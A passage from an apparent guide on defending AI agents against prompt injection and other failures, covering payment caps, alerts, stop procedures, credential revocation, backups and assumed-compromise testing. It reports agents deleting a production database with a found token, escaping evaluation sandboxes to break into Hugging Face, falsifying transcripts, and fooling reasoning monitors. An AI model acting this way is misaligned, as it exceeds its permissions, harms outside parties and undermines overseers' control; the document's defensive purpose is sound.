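The assistant can't edit the register, and staff confirm any change of bank details by calling a number they already have, since otherwise an attacker would write in with a new account number. The €2,000 limit covers all suppliers together, so splitting a payment doesn't get around it. It applies to any 24-hour period, because a limit that reset at midnight would let an attacker take €2,000 just before and €2,000 just after. The second person sees the register entry and the purchase order as well as the assistant's summary.

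On a busy day, genuine invoices use up the €2,000 by mid-morning, and the second person has to check every invoice after that. The firm accepts this extra checking because the assistant has already done the typing.

If the cap holds, which the firm has yet to test, one successful attack costs at most €2,000 instead of €50,000. At the upper bound of four successes a year, the expected loss is at most 4 × €2,000 = €8,000, well below the first criterion's limit of €20,000. A single payment of €2,000 is also far below the second criterion's limit of €25,000. The cap also leaves more room for error in the firm's guess of 200 attempts a year. At a 2% success rate, the assistant would meet the first criterion with up to 500 attempts a year. With 1,000 attempts, the expected loss would be €40,000 and the assistant would fail the criterion again.

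The register may also reduce the number of successful attacks. In the test, the assistant paid an account that the testers controlled, and the payment system would now block that payment. To succeed, an attacker would have to be a registered supplier or deceive staff into adding an account to the register. The firm will not include this reduction in its risk estimate until somebody has tested it.

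Neither limit protects the suppliers' bank details, so the firm also changes the design. The assistant now identifies each supplier by a number, and the payment system looks up the account. The assistant then has no bank details for an attacker to extract, except any that suppliers include in their emails.

The calculation also assumes that a successful attack uses up one day's allowance and then ends. If a hijacked assistant paid out €2,000 every day, the loss would pass €25,000 on the thirteenth day, so the firm has to be able to notice and stop the attack before then.

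## Detecting, stopping and recovering from an attack of unknown kind

The payment assistant's cap limits what an attacker can take in a day, but the loss keeps growing until someone notices. Most limits slow the harm without ending it, so an organisation also needs ways to detect a problem, stop the system and repair the damage. It can do most of this without knowing the cause. Staff who see customer records going to an unknown address can cut the connection first and find out afterwards whether a prompt injection, a bug or a dishonest colleague was responsible.

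### Why time matters

When harm continues at a steady pace,

loss ≈ rate of harm × time until someone stops the system

Suppose an insurer's AI agent looks up customer records and could copy 600 an hour if hijacked. The insurer caps it at 60 an hour, which should cut any leak by 90%. Then an attack starts on a Friday evening, and nobody notices until Monday evening.

| Records an hour | Time until the insurer stops the agent | Records leaked |
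|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 hour | 600 |
| 60 | 1 hour | 60 |
| 60 | 72 hours | 4,320 |

The capped agent leaks about seven times as many records over the weekend as an uncapped one would in an hour, so the slow alert more than cancels the benefit of the cap.

A faster alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. During that hour the capped agent leaks 60 records. Cutting the alert time from a minute to ten seconds would save about one record.

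Some harm happens too fast for a person to stop. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted files at that pace. At that rate, someone who stopped it after a minute would still have lost about 28,000 files. An organisation needs an automatic stop or a backup of the files to protect against this kind of harm.

### What the recent US guidance covers

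US agencies published two documents on incidents with AI agents in late 2026, but neither is mainly about attacks on AI systems. NIST wrote the earlier one, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

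The document covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. A footnote classes actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, so the hijacking of a payment assistant would not count as a control incident, though most of the practices would help the assistant's owner.

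The distinction is hard to apply during an incident because nobody yet knows why the agent acted. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* attributes this objection to a BleepingComputer article. Investigators can see an identity, its permissions and a log of its actions, but not the agent's intent. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, sponsored the article, but the objection is sound.

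The ten practices are voluntary and follow the course of an incident. Operators prepare by restricting what agents can reach, building ways to terminate them quickly, and training staff to respond. They monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. When an incident occurs, they preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, and verify that it is contained before restarting. They also inform the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

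CISA's alert of 30 November concerns attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, whether or not the victims use AI themselves. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names tools such as ARTEX and HexStrike, which automate stages of an intrusion. According to CISA, these tools increase the speed and number of attacks but don't change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA advises organisations to expose less to the internet, improve detection, and prepare and rehearse their response.

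In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance on adopting AI agents, which includes advice on attacks against AI systems themselves. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), states that it considers threats to agents as well as risks from their behaviour. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide, SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse and malfunction.

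| Guidance | What goes wrong | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on adopting agents | Someone attacks an agent, or it behaves unexpectedly | Target or cause |
| October practices | An agent breaks its operator's rules without instructions | Cause |
| CISA's November alert | Attackers use agents to break into a network | Attacker's tool |
| NIST's planned Part A | A cybersecurity incident involves an AI system | Mainly target |

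An organisation whose assistant has been hijacked can still use ideas from all of these, because most of the measures below work the same way whatever the cause.

### Logs of actions and tool calls

A useful log records every tool call with its time, its values, the identity that made it, and whether a control refused it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the October practices include tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. Logging only user requests would miss most of the activity. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests.

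Logging has to start before the attack, because an AI system may respond differently to the same input the next time. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that this makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. CISA recommends sending logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. A 2020 joint advisory, which Security Magazine summarised, recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year.

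A full log of prompts and replies also stores personal data that someone could steal. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence-keeping with their privacy and retention rules before an incident.

Without good logs, an organisation may also have to shut down more than necessary. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations could suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they fail to grasp an incident's scope. If the insurer's log shows that only one of its 12 agents opened the leaked records, the insurer may be able to leave the other 11 running.

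### Alerts on unusual outcomes

Defenders can notice an attack's effects without recognising the attack itself. An outcome alert is triggered by effects such as a jump in refunds or a burst of record lookups, whereas a filter checks for the attack's wording. CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that deviates from a system's normal operations.

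Staff first need some weeks of records, including a busy period, to know what is normal. They also have to choose an alert threshold. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the alert wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have ten false alarms a day to examine. A higher threshold makes it easier for an attacker who works slowly to avoid triggering the alert. Regularly comparing totals can catch what the alert misses. For example, a shop that compares each day's refunds with the goods customers returned would find a fraud of three refunds a day as well as one of three hundred.

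A canary is a decoy, such as an invented customer record, that no genuine task should touch, so any access to it is suspicious, whatever the cause. The October practices suggest using canaries to catch agents that go outside their intended boundaries. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers' agents to run into decoys because those agents currently tend to act quickly rather than stealthily. Someone has to plant the decoys in advance and keep them out of ordinary reports. They don't help against an attacker who goes straight to the one record they want.

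An attacker may also target the monitor. The agencies advise operators to keep agents away from monitoring processes and to treat the output being reviewed as a possible attack on the monitor. Ordinary code should count the records, because a second language model could fail for the same reason as the first. The workshop's participants also wanted logs of an agent's reasoning, since conventional monitoring may miss a prompt injection. Such logs could help explain an incident, but an organisation doesn't need them to detect that 4,000 records have left its systems.

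### A stop procedure with a named person in charge

Someone has to be able to stop the system without first asking for permission. CISA tells organisations to designate authorised users for "preapproved and tested containment actions", which Eddy (2026) describes as advance authorisation in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. CISA's alert sets no target time, so each organisation has to work out its own. If the insurer can tolerate a leak of 300 records and 60 leak each hour, it has five hours to stop the leak, including the time before anyone notices.

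The written procedure should therefore name a person and a deputy to cover nights and holidays, state which alerts justify a stop, and explain how to carry one out. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

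A manager may hesitate to stop the system because the alarm could be false. It helps if the company has agreed in advance, while nobody is under pressure, on how likely an attack must be to justify stopping. A rough calculation is enough. Suppose an hour's stoppage costs the company €500 and an hour of a real attack costs €5,000. Stopping for an hour to investigate is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 10%, so the manager does not need to be certain.

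This calculation omits a drawback of stopping early. An intruder who notices may change tactics, so the 2020 advisory lists acting too early among common mistakes in incident response. That advice suits a patient intruder who has several ways in and isn't yet doing much damage, but not an agent that is sending out customers' data. An organisation can reduce the conflict between stopping an attack and investigating it by freezing the agent instead of deleting it, which ends the harm and keeps the evidence.

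The October practices also cover automatic shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, and have a shutdown policy for monitor failures and tampering. Shutting down when the monitor fails is sensible for an agent under test, because a delay harms few people. A hospital would need to be more careful, because an attacker who could crash the monitor could also shut down the hospital's system.

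### Revoking credentials

Stopping the agent may not end the attack. An agent often works through several connected services, so isolating one machine may leave others under the attacker's control. An attacker who has copied the agent's credentials, the keys and tokens that give it access, no longer needs the agent. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes research by Elastic, a security software company, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

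Eight minutes is too little time to start looking for the credentials that need to be revoked. Saul therefore advises organisations to catalogue in advance every identity that belongs to software instead of a person, including service accounts and delegation tokens. The catalogue should also record who issued each credential and what will stop working without it. Each agent should have its own credentials, because revoking a shared one would also cut off uncompromised systems.

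Only the issuer can revoke some keys, and only at the account holder's request. In October, OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. It said the leak affected 1.4% of users, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could stop its own service, but affected users had to cancel their own keys with the providers, and some may not have known about the leak.

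The decision to revoke access is easier when it can be reversed. Google Cloud tells customers who suspect data theft to revoke the affected identity's roles until they finish investigating. They can restore the roles if the alarm was false.

### Rolling back data and model versions

In 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Nobody had attacked the company. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes founder Jer Crane's post about the events. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

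Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that he had no idea it could also delete production data, and that Railway asked for no confirmation. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. This is Crane's side of a dispute with a supplier, but he quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which suggests the two sides agreed on the main facts.

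An injection filter would not have helped, and no person could have reacted within nine seconds. The agent's rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but they didn't prevent the deletion. A separate copy of the data would have helped whatever the cause. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered, so it had evidently survived somewhere the token couldn't reach, but PocketOS could not have counted on that.

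Recovery copies must be out of reach of the AI system's permissions, including any it could gain from a key left in a file. A backup in a separate account is safe only if no credential for that account is stored where the AI system can read it. A&O Shearman's *Who Decides Which Systems Come Back First After An Attack?* (2026) reports that the law firm often finds backups that depend on the system controlling logins across the organisation. An attacker who controls that login system may be able to reach copies that the organisation believed nobody could alter.

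The copies must also go back to before the attack began. If someone started corrupting a database three weeks ago and the company keeps nightly copies for 14 days, every copy contains the damage. A copy from before the attack would be clean, but restoring it would lose three weeks of genuine changes unless the company can re-enter them from another record.

The same applies to models. The October practices include rebuilding from verified copies of the model's weights, the software around it and its tool settings. An organisation can do this only if it saved copies earlier and knows which ones it checked. Returning to an older model can undo the effects of poisoned training data, but the older model will still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

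Before operators restart a system, the agencies want them to confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay tests only one attack, but it is worth doing because the same attacker may try again.

### A fallback that does not use the AI system

A system is much easier to stop when the work can continue without it. The fallback might be staff with a spreadsheet, a paper form or a simple program with fixed rules. A second language model from another supplier is a poor fallback, since the same attack may defeat it.

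A fallback rarely has to cover everything. A&O Shearman suggests that an organisation may need only 20% to 30% of its systems to operate at a minimum level, and that business leaders should choose which ones, since they know what keeps the business running. The figure is a law firm's rule of thumb, but the advice to choose in advance is sound. If an AI system that answers 400 customer requests a day is shut down, and six employees can each handle 25 a day, the company can deal with 150 and should decide beforehand which requests to prioritise.

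Those employees also need access to the records without the agent, and they have to remember how to do the work. All of them may have forgotten after two years with an assistant, so a company may want employees to keep handling some cases themselves even when the system works well. Recovery drills can show whether the fallback is adequate.

### Notifying those affected

Telling people about an attack quickly lets them limit their own losses. A customer who learns that her card details have leaked can block the card, but if she hears a month later, someone may already have used it. The organisation should keep contact details and draft messages where the attacked system can't alter them, and should authorise someone in advance to send the messages. The logs should show whose data the system accessed. The organisation must also meet any legal duties to report the attack.

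Ariel Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the October document leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes objects that victims may hear of an incident too late and that the document gives too little attention to the identities agents use.

The agencies ask operators to create channels for outsiders to report incidents, and to notify everyone whose systems were compromised, even if those systems were not the final target. They also ask operators to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, and to revoke any credentials the agent accessed.

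The complaint that notices come too late is stronger. The practices are voluntary, and the notices are supposed to come from the companies whose agents did the damage. These companies also can't warn anyone until they know about the attack themselves. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August report on the incident. Even a prompt notice from OpenAI would have come too late for the first response. Potential victims therefore have to rely on their own logs, alerts and revocation plans, which work regardless of who sent the agent.

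### The payment assistant's daily check

The firm's estimate of €8,000 a year assumed that each successful attack would use only one day's allowance of €2,000. An attack that began on the Friday evening of a long weekend could use four allowances before Tuesday morning and cost €8,000 by itself. Four such attacks a year would cost €32,000, above the first criterion's limit of €20,000.

The firm therefore sets the payment system to refuse all further payments from the assistant once any payment has gone 24 hours without a bookkeeper checking it against the purchase orders. An attack over a long weekend, when nobody is at work, then costs the firm at most €2,000.

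If the bookkeeper misses the fraud at the first daily check, the attack can cost €4,000. Four such attacks would cost €16,000, which still meets the first criterion. If she misses each attack at the first two checks, the total is €24,000, which fails that criterion. A single attack would exceed the €25,000 in the second criterion only if she missed it 12 days in a row.

The finance manager or a deputy can withdraw the assistant's access to the payment system without consulting anyone. Staff would then pay urgent invoices by hand. The firm keeps copies of the supplier register and the suppliers' telephone numbers in an account that the assistant can't reach. It keeps the telephone numbers because an attacker may be reading the email. The bookkeeper's check is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, because she may tire of confirming payments and become less careful. The firm won't know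 if this happens unless it puts a false payment on one of her lists.

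## Testing the threat-independent measures

The firm's estimate for the payment assistant depends on a cap that nobody has tested. The firm's first test used 600 malicious emails to measure how often an attacker gains control of the assistant, but the cap matters only after that happens. To test a threat-independent measure, testers assume an attack has succeeded and measure the harm that follows.

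Sending the payment requests themselves also makes the testing much quicker for testers. Only 1% of the emails worked, so testing the cap 300 times would take about 30,000 emails, compared with 300 direct requests. Testers also don't have to keep up with attackers' latest wordings, since the payment system receives the same request whatever caused it.

### The assumed-compromise test

In an assumed-compromise test, testers first choose the worst action that the system's permissions allow. They should use the list of permissions actually in force, because the system's description may be years out of date. An insurer's agent that is meant to look up one customer at a time may also have permission to export the whole database. Each kind of harm needs its own test, because slowly copying customers' records may be the worst action for their privacy, while deleting the records may be the worst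 for the insurer's daily work.

The testers then issue that action directly, in place of the model. They use the agent's credentials and its usual connection to its tools, so each control receives the request as it would in a real attack. A tester who logged in as an administrator might bypass the controls being tested. To avoid real damage, the testers can use invented customers or accounts that the organisation owns. They can also work on a copy of the system, but the result may not apply to the original if the settings differ.

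Finally, they record what the measures blocked, what anyone detected, what staff could reverse, and how long each step took. For example, the insurer, which can tolerate a leak of 300 records, might run such a test one Friday evening without warning the staff on duty.

| Time | Event | Invented records copied |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Testers start copying, and the cap holds them to 60 records an hour | 0 |
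| 18:40 | An alert reaches the person on duty | 40 |
| 19:55 | The deputy stops the agent, but the testers still have its credentials | 115 |
| 20:10 | An engineer revokes the credentials, and the copying ends | 130 |

The insurer passes, with 130 records lost and no way to get them back. The longest delay in the log was the 75 minutes that staff took to act on the alert, so the insurer could improve by responding to alerts faster.

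Srivastava works through a similar test with invented numbers. In three of 20 trials, a malicious note made a customer-support agent request a refund above its limit. Testers then forced 25 such requests through to the refund system, which paid none of them. The upper bound on its failure rate was still 13.7%, above the 10% that the team had set beforehand, so the claim that the limit worked remained unresolved. The team added a separate authorisation service, which didn't stop the agent from requesting the refunds but blocked their payment. An independent reviewer forced 60 more requests, none of which was paid, and the bound fell to 6%. (Both bounds come from two-sided intervals, which give slightly higher upper bounds than one-sided ones.)

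Srivastava also grades the evidence for a control on four levels. At the first level, the control merely exists. At the second, somebody has reviewed its design. At the third, a test has measured its effectiveness against a threshold set in advance. At the fourth, an independent party has verified that evidence. A control against a serious harm must reach at least the third level before it counts in the risk estimate. This requirement is sensible because organisations can easily take credit for a control that merely exists.

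An assumed-compromise test doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, so the organisation still needs the earlier test. It also covers only the permissions the testers know about. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in an unrelated file, which nobody would have included in a list of its permissions. In a more demanding version, the testers start with everything the agent can read or connect to and look for further access from there. This takes skilled people, and even they can't show that they have found every route.

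### Configuration checks

A configuration check compares a measure's actual settings with the intended ones. It uses few enough resources to run every time the system starts. The best checks attempt the forbidden action. For instance, a small program inside a sandbox can try to open an outside website. If the page loads, the sandbox allows outside access, even if its settings file lists that access as blocked.

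*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, warns that assessors who use criteria for traditional IT systems may miss weaknesses specific to AI. It divides a system into environment, software platform, model and data, because the same control often needs a different check in each. For access control, an assessor might check who can log in to the server, who can replace the model file, and who can add documents that the model will read.

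Passing such a check shows only that the measure was on and had the intended settings at that moment. An administrator may change the settings later. The check can't show that the settings are strict enough or that the software enforcing them has no flaws.

### Disabling one measure at a time

Testers can also disable one measure, repeat the assumed-compromise test, and see how much more harm results. If the insurer switches off its alert and the copying continues until Monday, the alert is the only measure that would stop a leak over the weekend. If switching off a measure changes nothing, either another measure prevents the same harm or the disabled one never worked, and the testers need to find out which.

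A measure often fails only partly. Srivastava therefore suggests tests with partial outages, heavy load, and a failed monitor. A spending cap, for instance, needs a running total. If the payment system loses contact with the program that keeps the total, it must either refuse every payment or let payments through unchecked. A developer who wanted to avoid interruptions may have chosen to let them through, and the firm may not find out until it breaks the connection in a test.

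Disabling a real protection exposes the system during the test, so the test should be run on a copy or under close monitoring. Disabling one measure at a time also covers only single failures. An organisation with six measures needs six such tests, and another 15 to cover every pair. Most organisations won't run all 21, so they should start with the pairs that depend on the same login system, supplier or administrator.

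### Drills and tabletop exercises

In a stop drill, the person on duty actually stops the system, and an observer times the process from the first alert until somebody confirms that nothing is still running. Without that confirmation, the drill measures only how fast someone can give the stop command. Some drills should take place at night or on a holiday, when the deputy is in charge.

In a restore drill, staff rebuild the system on empty machines from the backup, using no credentials that the AI system could have reached. They then compare the restored records with the originals. Restoring a single file shows that the backup is readable but gives little idea of how long a full restore would take. Copying back two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, not counting the time needed to check the data and reconnect services.

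A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they appear. Srivastava calculates that if staff respond in time in all ten drills, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate still extends down to 69%, so they might fail in about three real incidents out of ten. Staff who expect a drill may also respond faster than usual.

Testers can assess the people who approve or check an AI system's actions by planting errors among their real cases. Srivastava gives credit for human oversight only if somebody has measured it this way at a realistic workload. A reviewer who can't block or reverse the action gets no credit, however many errors they notice.

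In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an attack talk through an invented one while an organiser adds new facts. In an afternoon they may discover that two managers each expect the other to make the decision, or that the only list of customers' telephone numbers is on the system they would have to switch off. Because they don't use the actual systems, they can't find out whether the stop procedure works or whether the backup restores. People in a meeting room may also describe what the plan requires instead of what they would do in a real attack at three in the morning.

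### Common-cause failure

Multiplying these measures' failure rates is as risky as it was for a filter and the model behind it. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if whatever defeats one also defeats the other.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats all the layers at once. If each layer fails with probability p, then approximately

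P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10%, this gives the following results. The last column uses the third power in place of the square.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A third layer reduces the risk tenfold if the failures are independent, but only from 2.6% to 2.1% if a fifth of them have a common cause. In that case, adding more layers would never bring the risk below 2%, so the organisation would do better to find and remove the common cause.

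Testers can search for common causes of failure by listing what each measure needs to work and looking for items that appear more than once. For example, a cap and an alert might read the same payment log. If the log stops, the cap's running total stays at zero and the alert never sounds. Testers can stop the log on purpose to see whether this happens.

Organisations seldom have enough data to estimate β. Srivastava therefore treats two controls as possibly dependent until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. For the two layers above, the organisation would enter 10% rather than 1% in its risk estimate. This is often too pessimistic, but it gives the organisation a reason to run the test.

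### What untested isolation cost in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's tests of hacking skills, which it ran in sandboxes it meant to keep off the public internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

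METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had also meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The reason to rely on isolation is that it should hold whatever the cause, but here it failed without an outside attacker. The agents were trying to get a good score on the evaluation, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

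#### Alerts and fixes at OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, which on-call staff traced to the evaluation, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a service the agents shared. They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again, and they later exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

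Testers can learn the most from the repair of 5 and 6 July, when engineers blocked the routes they knew about, which is a specific countermeasure. An assumed-compromise test would have started with an agent in full control of the rebuilt service and measured how far it could get. Even without finding the unknown flaw, the testers could have learned that control of this one service was enough to reach the internet, and OpenAI could have put another barrier behind the service before restarting.

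Stopping the agents was also slow. The alert that finally led to a full response came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since identified. A stop drill might have shown beforehand that nobody had a complete list of what was running.

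OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by type. It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging but weak evidence about the next incident, because engineers expanded this monitoring after they knew what the agents had done.

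The company concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls, and that these controls need repeated testing because the systems keep changing. Independence is hard to achieve. The 956 stored secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so an attacker who had taken over the secrets store might have been able to interfere with the monitor too.

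The logs also need testing. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may be about different records, and METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation. In an assumed-compromise test, the testers can check the log easily because they know exactly what they did and can compare it with what was recorded.

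#### The open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic on 30 July, reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

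A misconfiguration had left the evaluation environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the environment knew that the connection was open. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

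A program that tried to load a web page from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the open connection before the first run. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model under test try to escape first, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. This tests the sandbox against the model it will have to contain, but passing doesn't show that the sandbox would contain a more capable model.

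The first search for incidents missed one from January because it overlooked a set of transcripts. A later assessment by Anthropic added it as a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An organisation that relies on such a search can measure how much the search misses by planting a few invented incidents among the real records.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them, but monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package. The reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted it. This is a common-cause failure, because the same bad argument caused both the model's own restraint and the check on it to fail.

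In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The later assessment puts more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, but Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. An organisation can fix a network setting without first working out why a model misbehaved.

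### The payment assistant's second estimate

The firm now tests the assistant's cap. Over ten weeks, testers who know how the cap works make 300 attempts to get €50,000 past it. They use the assistant's own credentials to request payments to dummy suppliers in the register, whose accounts belong to the firm. An attempt counts as a failure of the cap if more than €2,000 leaves within 24 hours without a valid approval, or if the second person approves a false payment.

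The testers split the amount into small payments, send several at the same moment, try just before and after midnight, and restart the payment system halfway through. They need to vary the conditions because the cap is ordinary code, which normally treats identical requests the same way, so sending one request 300 times would provide little more evidence than sending it once.

The cap holds in all 300 trials. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The earlier test gave an upper bound of four successful attacks a year. If the cap holds, each costs €2,000, provided that the bookkeeper notices it at her first daily check. If the cap fails, each costs €50,000. The expected yearly loss is therefore at most

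4 × (0.99 × €2,000 + 0.01 × €50,000) = €9,920

This is higher than the €8,000 that the firm calculated assuming the cap never fails, but less than half of the €20,000 that the first criterion allows. A loss above €25,000 now requires both a successful attack and a failure of the cap. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, which is below the 5% that the second criterion allows, so the assistant meets both criteria.

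The estimate combines two bounds, and each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low could therefore be as high as 10%, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. To be 95% confident in both, the firm would need 97.5% confidence in each. The bounds would then rise to about 2.2% for the attacks and 1.2% for the cap, and the chance of a large loss would be about 5.1%, just over the limit. Another 100 trials without a failure would bring that chance back down to 3.9%.

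The second criterion also leaves little room for error in the firm's guess of 200 attempts a year. At these bounds, the assistant would fail that criterion if there were more than 256 attempts a year, but it would meet the first criterion with up to about 400. The firm should therefore count the attempts it can detect.

The 1% bound applies to the mix of conditions that the testers tried. If the cap fails only in one unusual situation, an attacker who discovers that situation will use it every time, so a programmer at the firm who didn't write the cap also reviews its code. The second person saw about six false requests every working day, which probably kept her more alert than four real frauds a year would.

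The bookkeeper needs a separate test. The firm plants ten false payments in her daily lists over two months, and she finds all ten. This gives a 95% lower bound of 74% on the share she would find. If she misses some frauds, attacks last longer, but the first criterion still holds as long as she finds at least 44% of the frauds at each check.

That calculation assumes the checks are independent. But if she misses a false invoice on Monday, she may well miss it again on Tuesday, so the loss could still pass €25,000 even if the cap holds. The finance manager therefore starts comparing each week's payments with the warehouse's delivery records, which nobody can alter by sending an email. If that comparison works, it limits the loss from such a fraud to about €14,000. The firm will have to test him too, by planting a few false payments.

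## Deciding, recording the decision and reviewing it

Meeting the criteria doesn't oblige anyone to launch a system. The payment assistant is within both of its limits, one of them narrowly, but the risk owner could still reject it.

### The risk owner's options

A risk owner can accept the remaining risk, add further measures, limit what the system is used for, share the loss with another party, or decide not to deploy the system. Suppose a clinic's assistant books appointments and answers questions about medicines, and testers find that a hostile message can make it state wrong doses. The clinic could have ordinary code check every dose against the clinic's own database. It could limit the assistant to booking appointments, or not deploy it and leave all the work to receptionists. It could also buy insurance, which would cover some of the loss but would not prevent a patient from taking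 a wrong dose.

In their framework for governing AI agents (*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, 2025), Khoo, Foo and Lee expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation has installed several controls. If that risk is unacceptable, they want further measures, "both technical and otherwise". Srivastava gives the decision-maker similar choices, except insurance, and adds escalation when the potential loss exceeds what that person is allowed to accept. The system then gets no new permissions until someone more senior has decided.

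### Why insurance does not reduce the harm

Before the firm capped the payment assistant, its cautious estimate was four successful attacks a year at €50,000 each. Suppose it had bought an insurance policy that covered everything above the first €5,000 of each loss. The firm would have borne €20,000 a year, with no single loss above €5,000, so the assistant would have met both criteria even though attackers would still have taken €200,000 a year. An insurer that knew these figures would expect to pay out €180,000 a year and would charge more than that, though one that didn't know them might charge less until the first renewal.

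Insurance is better suited to a loss that would ruin the firm but that other measures have made rare. A firm can also share losses through a contract, but a model supplier that limits its liability to a year's fees, say €6,000, would cover little of a €50,000 loss from fraud.

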